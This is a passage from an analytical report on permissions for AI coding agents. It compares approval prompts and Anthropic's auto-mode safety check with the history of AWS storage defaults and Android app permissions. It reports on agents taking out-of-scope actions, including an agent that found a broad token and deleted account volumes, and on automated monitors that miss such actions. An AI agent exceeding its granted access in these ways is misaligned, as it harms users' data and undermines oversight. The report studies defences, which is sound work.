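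These rules are much like Crane's token. Someone tired of approving a harmless test script could allow that one script, but the next script would bring another prompt. Allowing all Python programs stops these prompts permanently. The safer alternative is a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

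An independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), describes the same fatigue, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". These answers are self-reported, and the sample was recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so actual habits may well be worse.

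The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. A typical prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files, so a short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that choosing "always allow" reduces fatigue but quietly expands what the user trusts the agent to do.

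Some people who turn off prompts still pay attention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent. Watching the work may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, but it wouldn't help much against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

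### People against an automated check

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without review. If the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

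To compare the automated check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

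The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. People may take more care with their own systems. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But people could be four or five times as vigilant on real work and still do worse than the check.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

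Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such checks independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* and got much worse results. They gave three coding agents maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Whenever an agent tried to change something outside the benchmark's limits, they recorded whether its check allowed the change.

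| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |

The samples are small (24 such actions for Claude Code), and the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets (numbered work items). The benchmark treats other people's files as off limits, although the user never said so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would presumably have approved many of them too.

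The two tests are compatible because Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, while Yang, Zhou and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. An automated check seems good at recognizing dangerous commands but poor at inferring limits that nobody wrote down. A token that could delete only the user's own files would enforce the limit without the check having to infer it.

### From an option to the default

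Auto mode is also good for business. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise users who adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This may reflect who chose auto mode, since developers who already delegate a lot of work have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for that, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

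*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Longer runs presumably let Anthropic sell more usage, so the company would have a commercial reason to remove approval prompts even if they worked well.

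Anthropic introduced auto mode cautiously. It began on March 24 as an optional preview for Team customers, with advice to use it in isolated environments, and became available to everyone on July 10 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Twelve days later, Anthropic added a one-keystroke option to approval prompts that approves the command and switches to auto mode (Anthropic changelog, 2026).

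In September Anthropic stopped charging enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers for the check, and a later version made auto mode their default too. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that by November 12 auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Automated runs with no user present still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations with a special configuration for health data. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team customers in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Users can still choose Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

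For many users this is safer than what they had. Until August, the easiest way to stop the prompts was to bypass the checks or write a broad rule. Now the easiest choice includes a check, and auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on. In the paid test, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before the check let more through than people did. A 25% rise in code changes doesn't suggest an increase close to that size.

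People who actually read every approval request may be worse off with auto mode. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

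Auto mode also leaves the agent's permissions as broad as before. It might well have blocked the agent's search for tokens at PocketOS, but the domain token, which could delete every volume in the account, would still have been in the file. The payroll company Gusto uses auto mode and also restricts what its agents can reach, so an action that auto mode wrongly allows does less damage there. One of its engineers turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

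## Cloud misconfiguration and the change of storage defaults

People were hurriedly granting broad permissions long before they used AI agents. As companies moved their data onto computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, some accidentally left it open to anyone on the internet. Amazon has since made that mistake much harder. Companies also gave programs access to far more data than they needed, a related mistake that has been harder to fix and is closer to the problem with agents.

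### Two ways to expose data

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a storage service called S3, in which customers keep files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, new buckets have always been private by default. The owner can give others access with a bucket policy, which sets out who may do what, or with an older mechanism called an access control list, which can also apply to a single file. Either can make files public, so that anyone can reach them without a password. A program can also make a file public while uploading it, so the owner may never look at the setting.

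An organization may have a good reason to make a bucket public, such as hosting a website's images. But making it public is also a quick way to share a file with a partner who has no AWS account, or to get rid of an error message. Everything keeps working afterwards, so the owner may not notice the exposure until a stranger finds the files.

Fortune (2018) reports that the consulting firm Accenture exposed more than 137 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords, until a security researcher alerted it. Fortune also reports that in August 2018 a researcher found a public bucket in which Spyfone, which sold monitoring software to parents, had left several terabytes of photos from the people its customers were watching. TechBeacon also names Viacom, Verizon, Booz Allen Hamilton and Dow Jones, which could all afford security staff.

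Roles can expose data even when every bucket is private. A program running on AWS usually gets its access from a role, whose policy lists the operations and resources the role allows. An asterisk, or wildcard, in the policy means "all of them". Wildcards are convenient in quick-start guides because the author doesn't know what the reader's buckets are called and wants the example to work the first time. A reader who copies the example may create a role that can read every bucket in the account. Anyone who takes over the program can then read them too.

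### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers divide security between themselves and their customers, an arrangement AWS calls shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software behind its services, and the customer decides who may access its data. This is sensible up to a point, since AWS can't know which of a customer's files are secret, but it also makes customers responsible for most exposures.

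TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* says the S3 leaks are "not Amazon's fault" because buckets are private by default. AWSInsider's *Capital One Data Hack Leads to AWS Lawsuit* (2019) attributes most well-publicized exposures to users' settings rather than flaws in the cloud platforms. Amazon used the same defense in the Kiro outage, although it was both the provider and the customer in that case.

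The description is usually accurate about who made the mistake, but it leaves out who could most easily have prevented it. Senator Ron Wyden made this objection in a 2019 letter to Amazon, quoted by Compliance Alliance. If several organizations make similar configuration errors, he wrote, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs to be made safer". One exposed bucket may only show that its owner was careless, but when large companies keep making the same mistake, the settings are probably too easy to get wrong.

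### The Capital One breach

Wyden was writing about Capital One, a large American bank that stored customer data on AWS. On July 29, 2019, the bank announced that someone had stolen personal information about approximately 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of it came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019 and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. According to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*, the thief also obtained about 144,700 Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers.

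The thief got in through a badly configured firewall that Capital One had installed. AWS believed that the thief then used server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send a request of the outsider's choosing. Other systems answer the request because it comes from a server they trust. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the GitHub attack, except that the outsider misuses a server instead of an AI agent.

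The server's permissions then determined what the thief could take. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Wyden that Capital One had set permissions that were "likely broader than intended", as quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. AWS had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was probably right, because a firewall weakness shouldn't give anyone access to fourteen years of credit card applications.

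Encryption apparently didn't protect the Capital One data. *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* quotes a lawsuit alleging that a role's credentials automatically decrypt any data the role is allowed to read. If so, the encryption protected the data only from people without the role's permissions, which the thief had.

The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016. Capital One said the government believed it had recovered the data and had found no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

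Senators Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. According to CRN, they argued that Google had built in mandatory protections against forged requests in 2013 and Microsoft had done so in 2017, while Amazon had not. A security consultant, Scott Piper, had emailed Amazon about the weakness more than a year before the breach, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack*. Amazon called the senators' letter "baseless" and said the thief already had enough access to use other methods.

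That reply is a good argument for narrower permissions, which limit the damage whichever method an attacker uses, but a weaker defense of Amazon. Although only Capital One knew what its programs needed to read, Amazon could have protected every customer's servers against forged requests, as its competitors had. CIO Dive reports that Amazon did promise to scan the internet for problems with customers' firewalls, while still holding Capital One responsible for the gaps.

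### Who paid

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that in or around 2015 the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud, and that it lacked adequate network security and controls against data loss. The bank's internal auditors missed many weaknesses, and the board failed to act effectively on some that they did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order doesn't name the breach or mention role permissions.

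According to Mondaq, the OCC had imposed only one earlier penalty for breaking the same information security guidelines, for $180,000. A bank planning its move in 2015 therefore had little reason to expect a fine of this size.

Customers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon, which ended in a $190 million settlement covering about 98 million Americans. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved it in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The fund comes to $1.94 per person, and the customers' lawyers asked for $63.3 million of it in fees. But most of those people didn't file a claim, and the lawyers expected the fund to pay valid claims for out-of-pocket losses in full or nearly so. Everyone in the class could also get at least three years of help against identity theft.

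Capital One probably paid the whole $190 million. The law firm Moore & Van Allen describes the payment as Capital One's, and Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the bank had already set aside the full amount, which it wouldn't have needed to do if Amazon had agreed to pay half. Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties, says the two companies agreed to pay together but didn't disclose how they would divide the amount, so it assumes an even split and lists $95 million against Amazon.

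The fine and the American settlement total $270 million. In July 2026, seven years after the breach, Charney Lawyers' *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026) announced that Capital One would pay another $35 million (presumably Canadian dollars) to people in Canada outside Quebec, subject to a court hearing that September.

A court nearly ruled on whether Amazon was also responsible for the breach. In September 2020 a judge let most of the customers' claims go ahead, including claims against Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). Amazon later asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial, but the parties settled before the judge decided. Capital One and Amazon both denied liability, and the settlement released both from the customers' claims.

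### How AWS closed its buckets

AWS had started dealing with public buckets before the Capital One breach. In November 2017 it began marking them with an orange label and listing them first on the owner's screen. It also made an automated check of bucket permissions free. TechTarget wrote that "none of this seemed to work". That impression was based on further leaks, and there might have been even more without the warnings. But the label wasn't enough for every owner, since Spyfone's exposure came to light nine months later.

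Three months after the Spyfone discovery, AWS introduced Block Public Access, which AWSInsider (2018) presented as a response to a "rash of data leaks". It has four settings, two for access control lists and two for bucket policies. In each pair, one setting rejects new grants of public access and the other overrides existing ones. A customer can apply the settings to one bucket or to a whole account, and changing a single bucket's settings can't undo an account-wide block.

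From then on, all four settings were on for any new bucket that a customer created through the AWS website. Many companies create buckets with scripts and templates instead, and the settings stayed off for those buckets unless someone turned them on. More than four years later, AWS made the settings the default for new buckets created this way too. It announced the change on December 13, 2022, began applying it on April 5, 2023, and had finished in every region by April 28.

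| Date | What AWS changed | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Labeled public buckets and listed them first | Notice the label and close the bucket |
| November 2018 | Offered the block, and switched it on for new buckets made on its website | Switch it on for existing buckets and those made by scripts |
| April 2023 | Switched it on for all new buckets | Switch it on for existing buckets |

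Buckets were already private by default before the change, but one wrong setting could make a bucket public. Now the same setting produces an error unless the customer has first removed the block. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that removing it requires a separate permission, which a company can withhold from most of its staff. Customers can still make a bucket public, but they are much less likely to do so by accident.

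It is harder to say how many leaks this prevented. Neither of AWS's blog posts on the block gives the number of public buckets before or after. A fall in that number wouldn't prove that the new default was responsible, because customers were also seeing warnings and reading about other companies' breaches. A better test would compare buckets created by scripts just before April 2023 with buckets created by similar scripts just after. Even a large difference might barely change the total at first, since the new default didn't apply to older buckets.

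### Why AWS acted, and why it left old buckets alone

AWS said it wanted to stop customers from exposing data through "a simple mistake or misunderstanding". It also had commercial reasons, since stories about leaks named Amazon even when a customer had chosen the setting that exposed the data. AWSInsider called them "a continuing problem for the company".

Closing new buckets also cost AWS very little. Customers pay to store private files as well as public ones, and AWS (2022) expected only a "few applications" to need public access or the older access control lists. If the vendor in the worked example had earned only $3,000 from broad access, the share of the added loss above which it would refuse the grant would have fallen from 27% to 1%. Bad publicity alone could easily cost a company 1% of the added loss, which may be why AWS acted on public buckets without a court or regulator forcing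 it to.

AWS probably waited from 2018 until 2023 because the change would disrupt customers. Someone who creates a bucket on the website and gets an error can read the message and remove the block, but a script that has created public buckets for years stops working. AWS gave customers nearly four months' notice and told them to review their code.

Existing buckets were a bigger problem. AWS said the 2023 change would not affect them, but its announcement didn't explain why. The likely reason is that AWS could tell which buckets were public but not which were public by mistake. Blocking all public buckets would have broken websites that relied on them. In 2018, AWS had told customers who blocked public access across an account to check that their applications still worked.

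This choice kept existing applications working but did not protect people whose data was already exposed. AWS could instead have asked the owner of each public bucket to confirm that it should stay open, and closed it if nobody replied after several warnings. That would have broken some neglected websites, and AWS would have received the complaints. If AWS left a forgotten bucket open, the people whose data was in it might never find out about the exposure.

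### Why roles stayed broad

Block Public Access would not have prevented the Capital One breach. It was available eight months before the bank announced the breach, but it only stops access by the public, and the thief used permissions that Capital One had granted.

AWS can't fix roles in the same way because it has no equivalent setting to switch off. A new role has no permissions, just as a new bucket is private, but most programs can't work until someone adds permissions. Blocking every wildcard would stop a backup program that needs to read every bucket, but as long as wildcards are allowed, a hurried customer can use one for a program that needs a single file.

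Software can determine whether a bucket policy allows public access by analyzing the policy alone, and AWS does this with automated reasoning. Whether a role is too broad also depends on what the program using it does, which the customer may not know and AWS knows even less about. In 2023, the year AWS began blocking public access to new buckets by default, Microsoft still found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

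### What carries over to agents

The person setting up an agent is in much the same position as the person who made a storage bucket public. Both want something to work, and a narrow default won't help them for long if the first error message leads them to a setting that removes every limit. AWS buckets were private by default from the start, but making one public by accident became difficult only after AWS added a second barrier.

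Defaults also have to cover the way people actually set things up. AWS protected buckets made on its website years before it protected those made by scripts. Railway made the same mistake when it delayed only the deletions made on its website.

But deciding what access an agent needs is much more like configuring a role than blocking public access to a bucket. As the GitHub example showed, the right permissions can change from one request to the next, so no vendor can choose them in advance for every customer. Most customers never needed public buckets and lost nothing when AWS blocked public access, but narrowing an agent's access can stop tasks that customers care about.

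A few agent permissions, such as those to delete backups or make a private repository public, are closer to public storage access because hardly any everyday task requires them. A vendor could block these actions by default and require a separate, deliberate step to allow them, without working out what else each customer's agent needs.

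## Mobile app permissions and the power of the app stores

AWS could make its storage buckets private by changing a setting in its own product. Phones are a closer parallel to AI agents, because one company makes the software that asks for access and another controls the system that grants it. Outside developers decide what their apps request, while Google and Apple control the operating systems and the main app stores. For years Android developers requested more access than their apps needed, and Google made little progress in stopping them until it began refusing to publish apps that broke its rules.

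### All or nothing at installation

In early versions of Android, a user installing an app saw the permissions its developer had requested and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2. Some, such as permission to change the wallpaper, could annoy a user but do no harm. Android classed others as "dangerous" because they could cost money or expose private information, for example by letting an app send text messages or read the contact list. An app kept its permissions until the user uninstalled it. Someone who wanted a game but didn't want it to read their contacts had to allow that access or go without the game, much like the deployer in the worked example that had to take read and write access together.

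Felt and colleagues built Stowaway, a tool that works out from an app's code which permissions it could use and compares them with the ones the app requests. They first had to find out which operations required a permission. Google's documentation covered 78 of them, and the team's tests found 1,259.

They then examined 940 apps, 40 by hand and 900 automatically. Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 (35.8%) as over-privileged. Among the 795 apps whose code it could trace completely, about 30% were over-privileged after adjusting for false alarms. Most of the flagged apps in that group had only one unnecessary permission, and 94% had four or fewer.

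Many of these unnecessary permission requests were mistakes. Of the apps that needlessly asked to use the camera, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission. Developers confused permissions with similar names and forgot to remove ones they had added for testing. One copied permission matched a false claim on the third-highest Google result for the topic.

But Android also gave developers a reason to ask for too much on purpose. It installed updates automatically unless the new version wanted more permissions, so a developer who expected to need a permission next year did better to request it now. (Backstory's list of Salesforce permissions, with its entry for future enhancements, suggests that the habit has survived.)

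### Advertising and the price of an app

Stowaway could detect only permissions that an app never used, so it missed those used for the developer's benefit. If a game's advertising code reads the phone's location, the game is using its location permission, and Stowaway would not flag it. The one-third figure is therefore a fairly good measure of error but hardly reflects commercial motive.

In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times. Only 14 of the additions resulted from changes in Android. About two thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission. Embedded advertising code needed two of the most requested permissions, internet access and access to the phone's state and identity.

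Many of the additions must have supported new features, so 857 is not a count of excess permissions. The sample also consists of apps that stayed popular and kept releasing versions, which are the most likely to grow. However, the growth wasn't confined to a few successful apps. Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took quarterly snapshots of Google's store for a year and found that every three months, 13.8% of updated apps asked for additional permissions.

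*When Private Information Settles the Bill* (Kummer and Schulte, 2016) examines whether money explains apps' permission requests by comparing free and paid apps, using data on about 300,000 apps from 2012 and 2014. It also identifies 496 pairs in which a developer offered essentially the same app in free and paid versions. Permissions that only the free version requests are ones the app can do without.

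| | All free apps | All paid apps | Free twins | Paid twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one privacy-sensitive permission | 50% | 22% | 52% | 22% |
| Average number of such permissions | 1.14 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Internet access | 82% | 44% | 100% | 28% |
| Advertising-related permissions | 58% | 21% | 86% | 8% |

In 191 of the 496 pairs, the free version asked for more privacy-sensitive permissions than the paid one, and the reverse happened once. The same developer had already built a version that worked without the extra permissions, so confusion about the documentation can't explain the difference. Developers were apparently collecting data from users of the free version instead of charging them.

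The evidence on price levels is less consistent. Among paid apps, those with a privacy-sensitive permission cost about 12% more, perhaps because they did more. But when Kummer and Schulte followed apps whose prices changed, having such a permission was associated with a price about 10% lower. Fewer than 2% of paid apps changed their price during the five months, so this second result comes from an unusual group.

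Users seem to have cared somewhat about permissions. Each additional privacy-sensitive permission was associated with about 10% fewer installations, after adjustment for price and other features, but there was no clear effect in the 496 closest pairs of apps. A developer that expected to lose a tenth of its users by requesting a permission could still make more money if advertisers paid enough for data about the rest.

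### The apps that waited

Android 6.0, released in late 2015, ended the all-or-nothing choice. Users could install an app without granting any dangerous permissions, and the app then had to ask for each one while running. A user could refuse a map app's request for contacts and still use the map.

The new rule applied only to apps built for Android 6.0 or later. A developer could keep building for an older version, and the app would still receive every permission it requested at installation, even on a new phone. Apple had forced all apps to comply when it made a similar change in 2012, but Google gave developers about three years to comply because Android ran on so many different devices.

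That delay let researchers test developers' motives. For *Delaying Informed Consent*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) installed 13,599 of the most popular apps on simulated phones and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018 to see when each app moved to the new system and which permissions it requested. They sorted the apps into narrow groups with similar uses and called a permission essential if more than 75% of a group requested it. Most navigation apps request location, for example, but few request the phone's call log.

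Apps that requested more dangerous permissions relative to harmless ones moved later. When Mayya and Viswanathan separated essential from non-essential dangerous permissions, only the non-essential ones predicted delay. Games, social and dating apps, and phone utilities such as messaging moved later than video and other media apps.

Developers might also put off an upgrade because they were overworked or because their users all had old phones. Mayya and Viswanathan adjusted for the size of the developer and the popularity of the app, but their best evidence against these explanations is that the apps that delayed moving to Android 6.0 had not delayed moving to Android 5, which kept blanket permissions. Developers who were simply slow to upgrade should have delayed both moves.

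The 75% rule is crude, since an app with a new idea will need permissions that its competitors don't. The rule would therefore mislabel some honest developers, but those errors don't explain why the developers it flagged were slower to adopt the version that let users refuse permissions.

The published version of *Delaying Informed Consent* adds that apps that displayed advertising and asked for too much access were more likely to delay, and that delaying reduced apps' downloads and ratings. Some companies thus kept their broad access but lost part of their audience. They may not have foreseen the loss, and the study doesn't measure what the data earned them. Even so, this is much better evidence of deliberate resistance than anything in the cloud storage case, where most of the excess access came from carelessness. Viswanathan said in Maryland Today's *App Developers' Bad Behavior Doesn't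 Pay* that he and Mayya had expected operational reasons for the delays but found "strategic intent."

Apps that did upgrade asked for slightly fewer permissions. Mayya and Viswanathan matched 2,628 upgraded apps with 2,628 similar apps that hadn't upgraded. The upgraded apps kept their essential permissions but cut non-essential dangerous ones by 6% from an average of about 2.7 per app, or roughly one permission for every six apps.

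Users could also refuse requests themselves, but they usually accepted them. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), 157 participants accepted 84% of requests over six weeks. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, and people refused more often than Claude Code's users do. Still, asking at the time of use gave people a choice but did little to change what apps asked for.

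### When Google refused to publish

In December 2017, Google set a deadline for developers that had put off moving to newer versions of Android. *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* (Cunningham, 2017) announced that, from August 2018, the store would accept new apps only if they were built for Android 8.0 or later. The same rule would apply to updates of existing apps from November, and the minimum version would rise every year. After that, a developer could keep blanket permissions only if it stopped updating its app.

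Cunningham (2019) reported that more than 150,000 apps added run-time permissions during 2018. Some would have done so anyway, and Google didn't say how many apps still lacked them. But even the developers with the most reason to wait now had to add them before releasing a new version.

Google at first exempted apps that nobody updated, much as AWS had exempted old buckets. Google (2022) then announced that from November of that year its requirements would extend to existing apps built for an Android version more than two years behind the latest major release. Google could be stricter than AWS because an app that stops reaching new users does less harm to its owner than a company website that goes offline.

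The rule did not apply outside the store. More than 95% of the spyware that Google detected elsewhere was deliberately built for versions before Android 6.0, so it did not have to ask for permission while running. This suggests that run-time permissions were a real obstacle for spyware makers. Google responded by warning users who tried to install new apps built for old versions, and large Chinese app stores planned to adopt a similar minimum version in 2019.

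Google went further with text messages and call logs. In October 2018, Bankhead (2018) announced that only a user's chosen default texting app could read text messages, and only their chosen default calling app could read the call log. Developers had 90 days to remove the permissions or apply for an exception. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, said the store would then remove apps that had done neither.

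Reviewers considered whether an average user would understand why that type of app needed the data, how important the permission was to the app's main purpose, and whether a narrower method would do. A narrower method was often enough. For example, many apps read text messages only to confirm a user's phone number with a code, and Google offered a separate tool that did this without giving the app access to the rest of the inbox.

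*How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) reports that the number of apps with access to this data fell by 98%, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their core function. This is Google's own figure, given without a starting number, and part of the fall may come from apps that left the store. But many developers were affected, since tens of thousands had already changed their apps or applied for an exception by January 2019, and no estimate of the effect of run-time prompts is close to 98%.

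XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* reported that the rule also forced some legitimate apps to abandon useful features. Google later added an exception for task automation apps and approved Tasker, a well-known one. Automation apps are the closest equivalent to AI agents on older phones. They do whatever the user sets them up to do, so a reviewer can't reject a permission as irrelevant to their purpose.

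### Apple's tracking prompt

In 2021 Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule began requiring apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app doesn't get the identifier that advertisers use to connect that activity. The rule targeted the commercial value of data rather than access to the phone. In the terms of the worked example, it reduced the gain from broad access instead of raising the developer's share of the loss.

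Facebook had warned of catastrophe for developers and advertisers. Jeffrey describes the platforms' reported losses in *Social media platforms reportedly lost nearly $10 billion*. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* examines online shops that advertised on them. The Meta advertisements most dependent on tracking, those aimed at likely buyers, had a 37% lower click-through rate after the change. Shops that relied heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that relied on it less, depending on the estimation method. Smaller companies bore most of the loss.

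App developers fared much better. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared apps on Apple's store with those on Google's during the 18 months around the change. The number of apps on Apple's store fell at first because fewer new ones arrived, then quickly recovered. Developers' use of advertising code fell modestly, and users' ratings and reviews barely changed.

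Together, these studies weaken the claim that restricting data would ruin the apps that depended on it. But the restriction still caused losses, some of them to small shops that had no say in Apple's rule. A store that restricts access therefore creates externalities of its own. A full account of Apple's prompt would have to weigh the shops' losses against the value of privacy to phone users, which neither study measures.

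### Privacy rules as a weapon against rivals

An app store's owner can use its power to reject apps that collect too much data to keep out competitors as well. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* raises this concern about privacy measures imposed by private companies. Apple sells advertising in its own store, so it could benefit from a rule that makes other companies' advertising less effective.

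The study of online shops found that they moved spending from Meta to Google, which isn't what one would expect if the rule had simply diverted the business to Apple. But Apple's privacy decision shifted money between two other large companies, and such a decision can take business from a company whatever the motive behind it.

Google's rule on text messages raises a similar difficulty, because reserving messages for the user's chosen texting app helps whichever company supplied the preinstalled one, which many users never change. That holds even if Google applied the same criteria to everyone, including dozens of its own apps, as Bankhead wrote. Preinstalled apps had long had advantages over the rest. Users usually could not remove them, and Wei and colleagues found that 66% of them were over-privileged, compared with about 45% of the popular outside apps.

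App stores should still stop apps that don't need text messages, such as flashlight apps, from reading them. But they should have to publish their criteria and apply them to their own products. Otherwise a store can cut excess access and keep the benefits of broad access for itself. The same rule is the sensible answer to Google's objections over rival assistants on Android.

### Who could refuse an AI agent

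Google first showed users which permissions an app wanted, then let them choose at the time of use, and finally refused some requests itself. Developers kept adding permissions even when users could see the full list, and those who asked for too much delayed adopting run-time prompts for as long as Google let them. They complied when they would otherwise lose access to the store. Refusal worked best for text messages and call logs, where Google could list the few good reasons for access and offer narrower tools to most other developers.

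No single store has that power over workplace agents. Anyone can download and run OpenClaw, and a company can build its own agent. But an agent isn't much use without access to a company's data, and services such as GitHub, Salesforce, Google and Microsoft often hold that data and can refuse to let an agent connect. Salesforce used this power after the Drift thefts, when it and Salesloft revoked the chatbot's tokens. It could use the same power earlier, by requiring a vendor to explain why a chatbot needs to read every support case before letting any customer install the chatbot.

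The services have only partial control. When a user creates a token and pastes it into a file, as Crane did, the service may not know what software will use it. An agent that works through a browser with its user's login can look like the user, and one of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that the agent didn't identify itself properly. Even then, a service can limit what any one token allows without knowing who will hold it.

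A service may also be reluctant to be strict with the companies that build on it, as Microsoft was in the days of Windows NT. If it sells its own agent, though, it is tempted to be strict only with competitors. Google had less to lose by restricting access to text messages, because it presumably earned little from letting outside apps read them.

Agent vendors and deploying organizations could act as gatekeepers too. OpenAI decides which apps its agents can connect to, but refusing a connection makes its own product less useful. An employer can ban any agent from its systems, and a large customer can make a vendor narrow its requests, but in the worked example the employer made the bad grant itself. The services that hold the data are probably the nearest equivalent to an app store, but each would have to act separately, and the Tasker exception shows how hard their reviews would be. Google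 could ask why a flashlight app needed someone's messages, but a general-purpose agent may need them for one task and not for the next.

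## Narrower defaults for agents and what they cost

A narrow default for agents has to let access grow and shrink as the work changes. It also has to be less trouble than a broad token, or people will go back to using one. Several designs are meant to do both, but they differ considerably in who has to build them and how often they block access the agent needs.

### Tokens that cover one task

The simplest design gives the agent a token for the task at hand and lets it expire. GitHub already supports most of this. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub App (a program registered with GitHub) can grant tokens that last one hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. When a user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent product would request a token for reading issues there and let it expire after use. If the user then wants a failing build fixed,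 the product would request another token that can write code.

The agent's vendor has to build this for each service it connects to, and the service has to offer scopes that are narrow enough. Railway apparently had no token just for managing domains. Expiry alone might still have saved PocketOS, because Crane's token could have expired before the agent found it.

Checking each action as it happens doesn't remove access the agent no longer needs. An agent can make only permitted calls all afternoon and still hold a write permission it last needed at nine in the morning. An attacker who takes over the agent gets that permission too. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this leftover access separately from access the agent never needed.

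A short-lived token can still be too broad. OAuth scopes usually allow a type of operation, such as making bank transfers, without limiting the amount or the recipient. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that each service work out from the user's request which calls it should expect. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's language model turns the request into a formula for the payment, and Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

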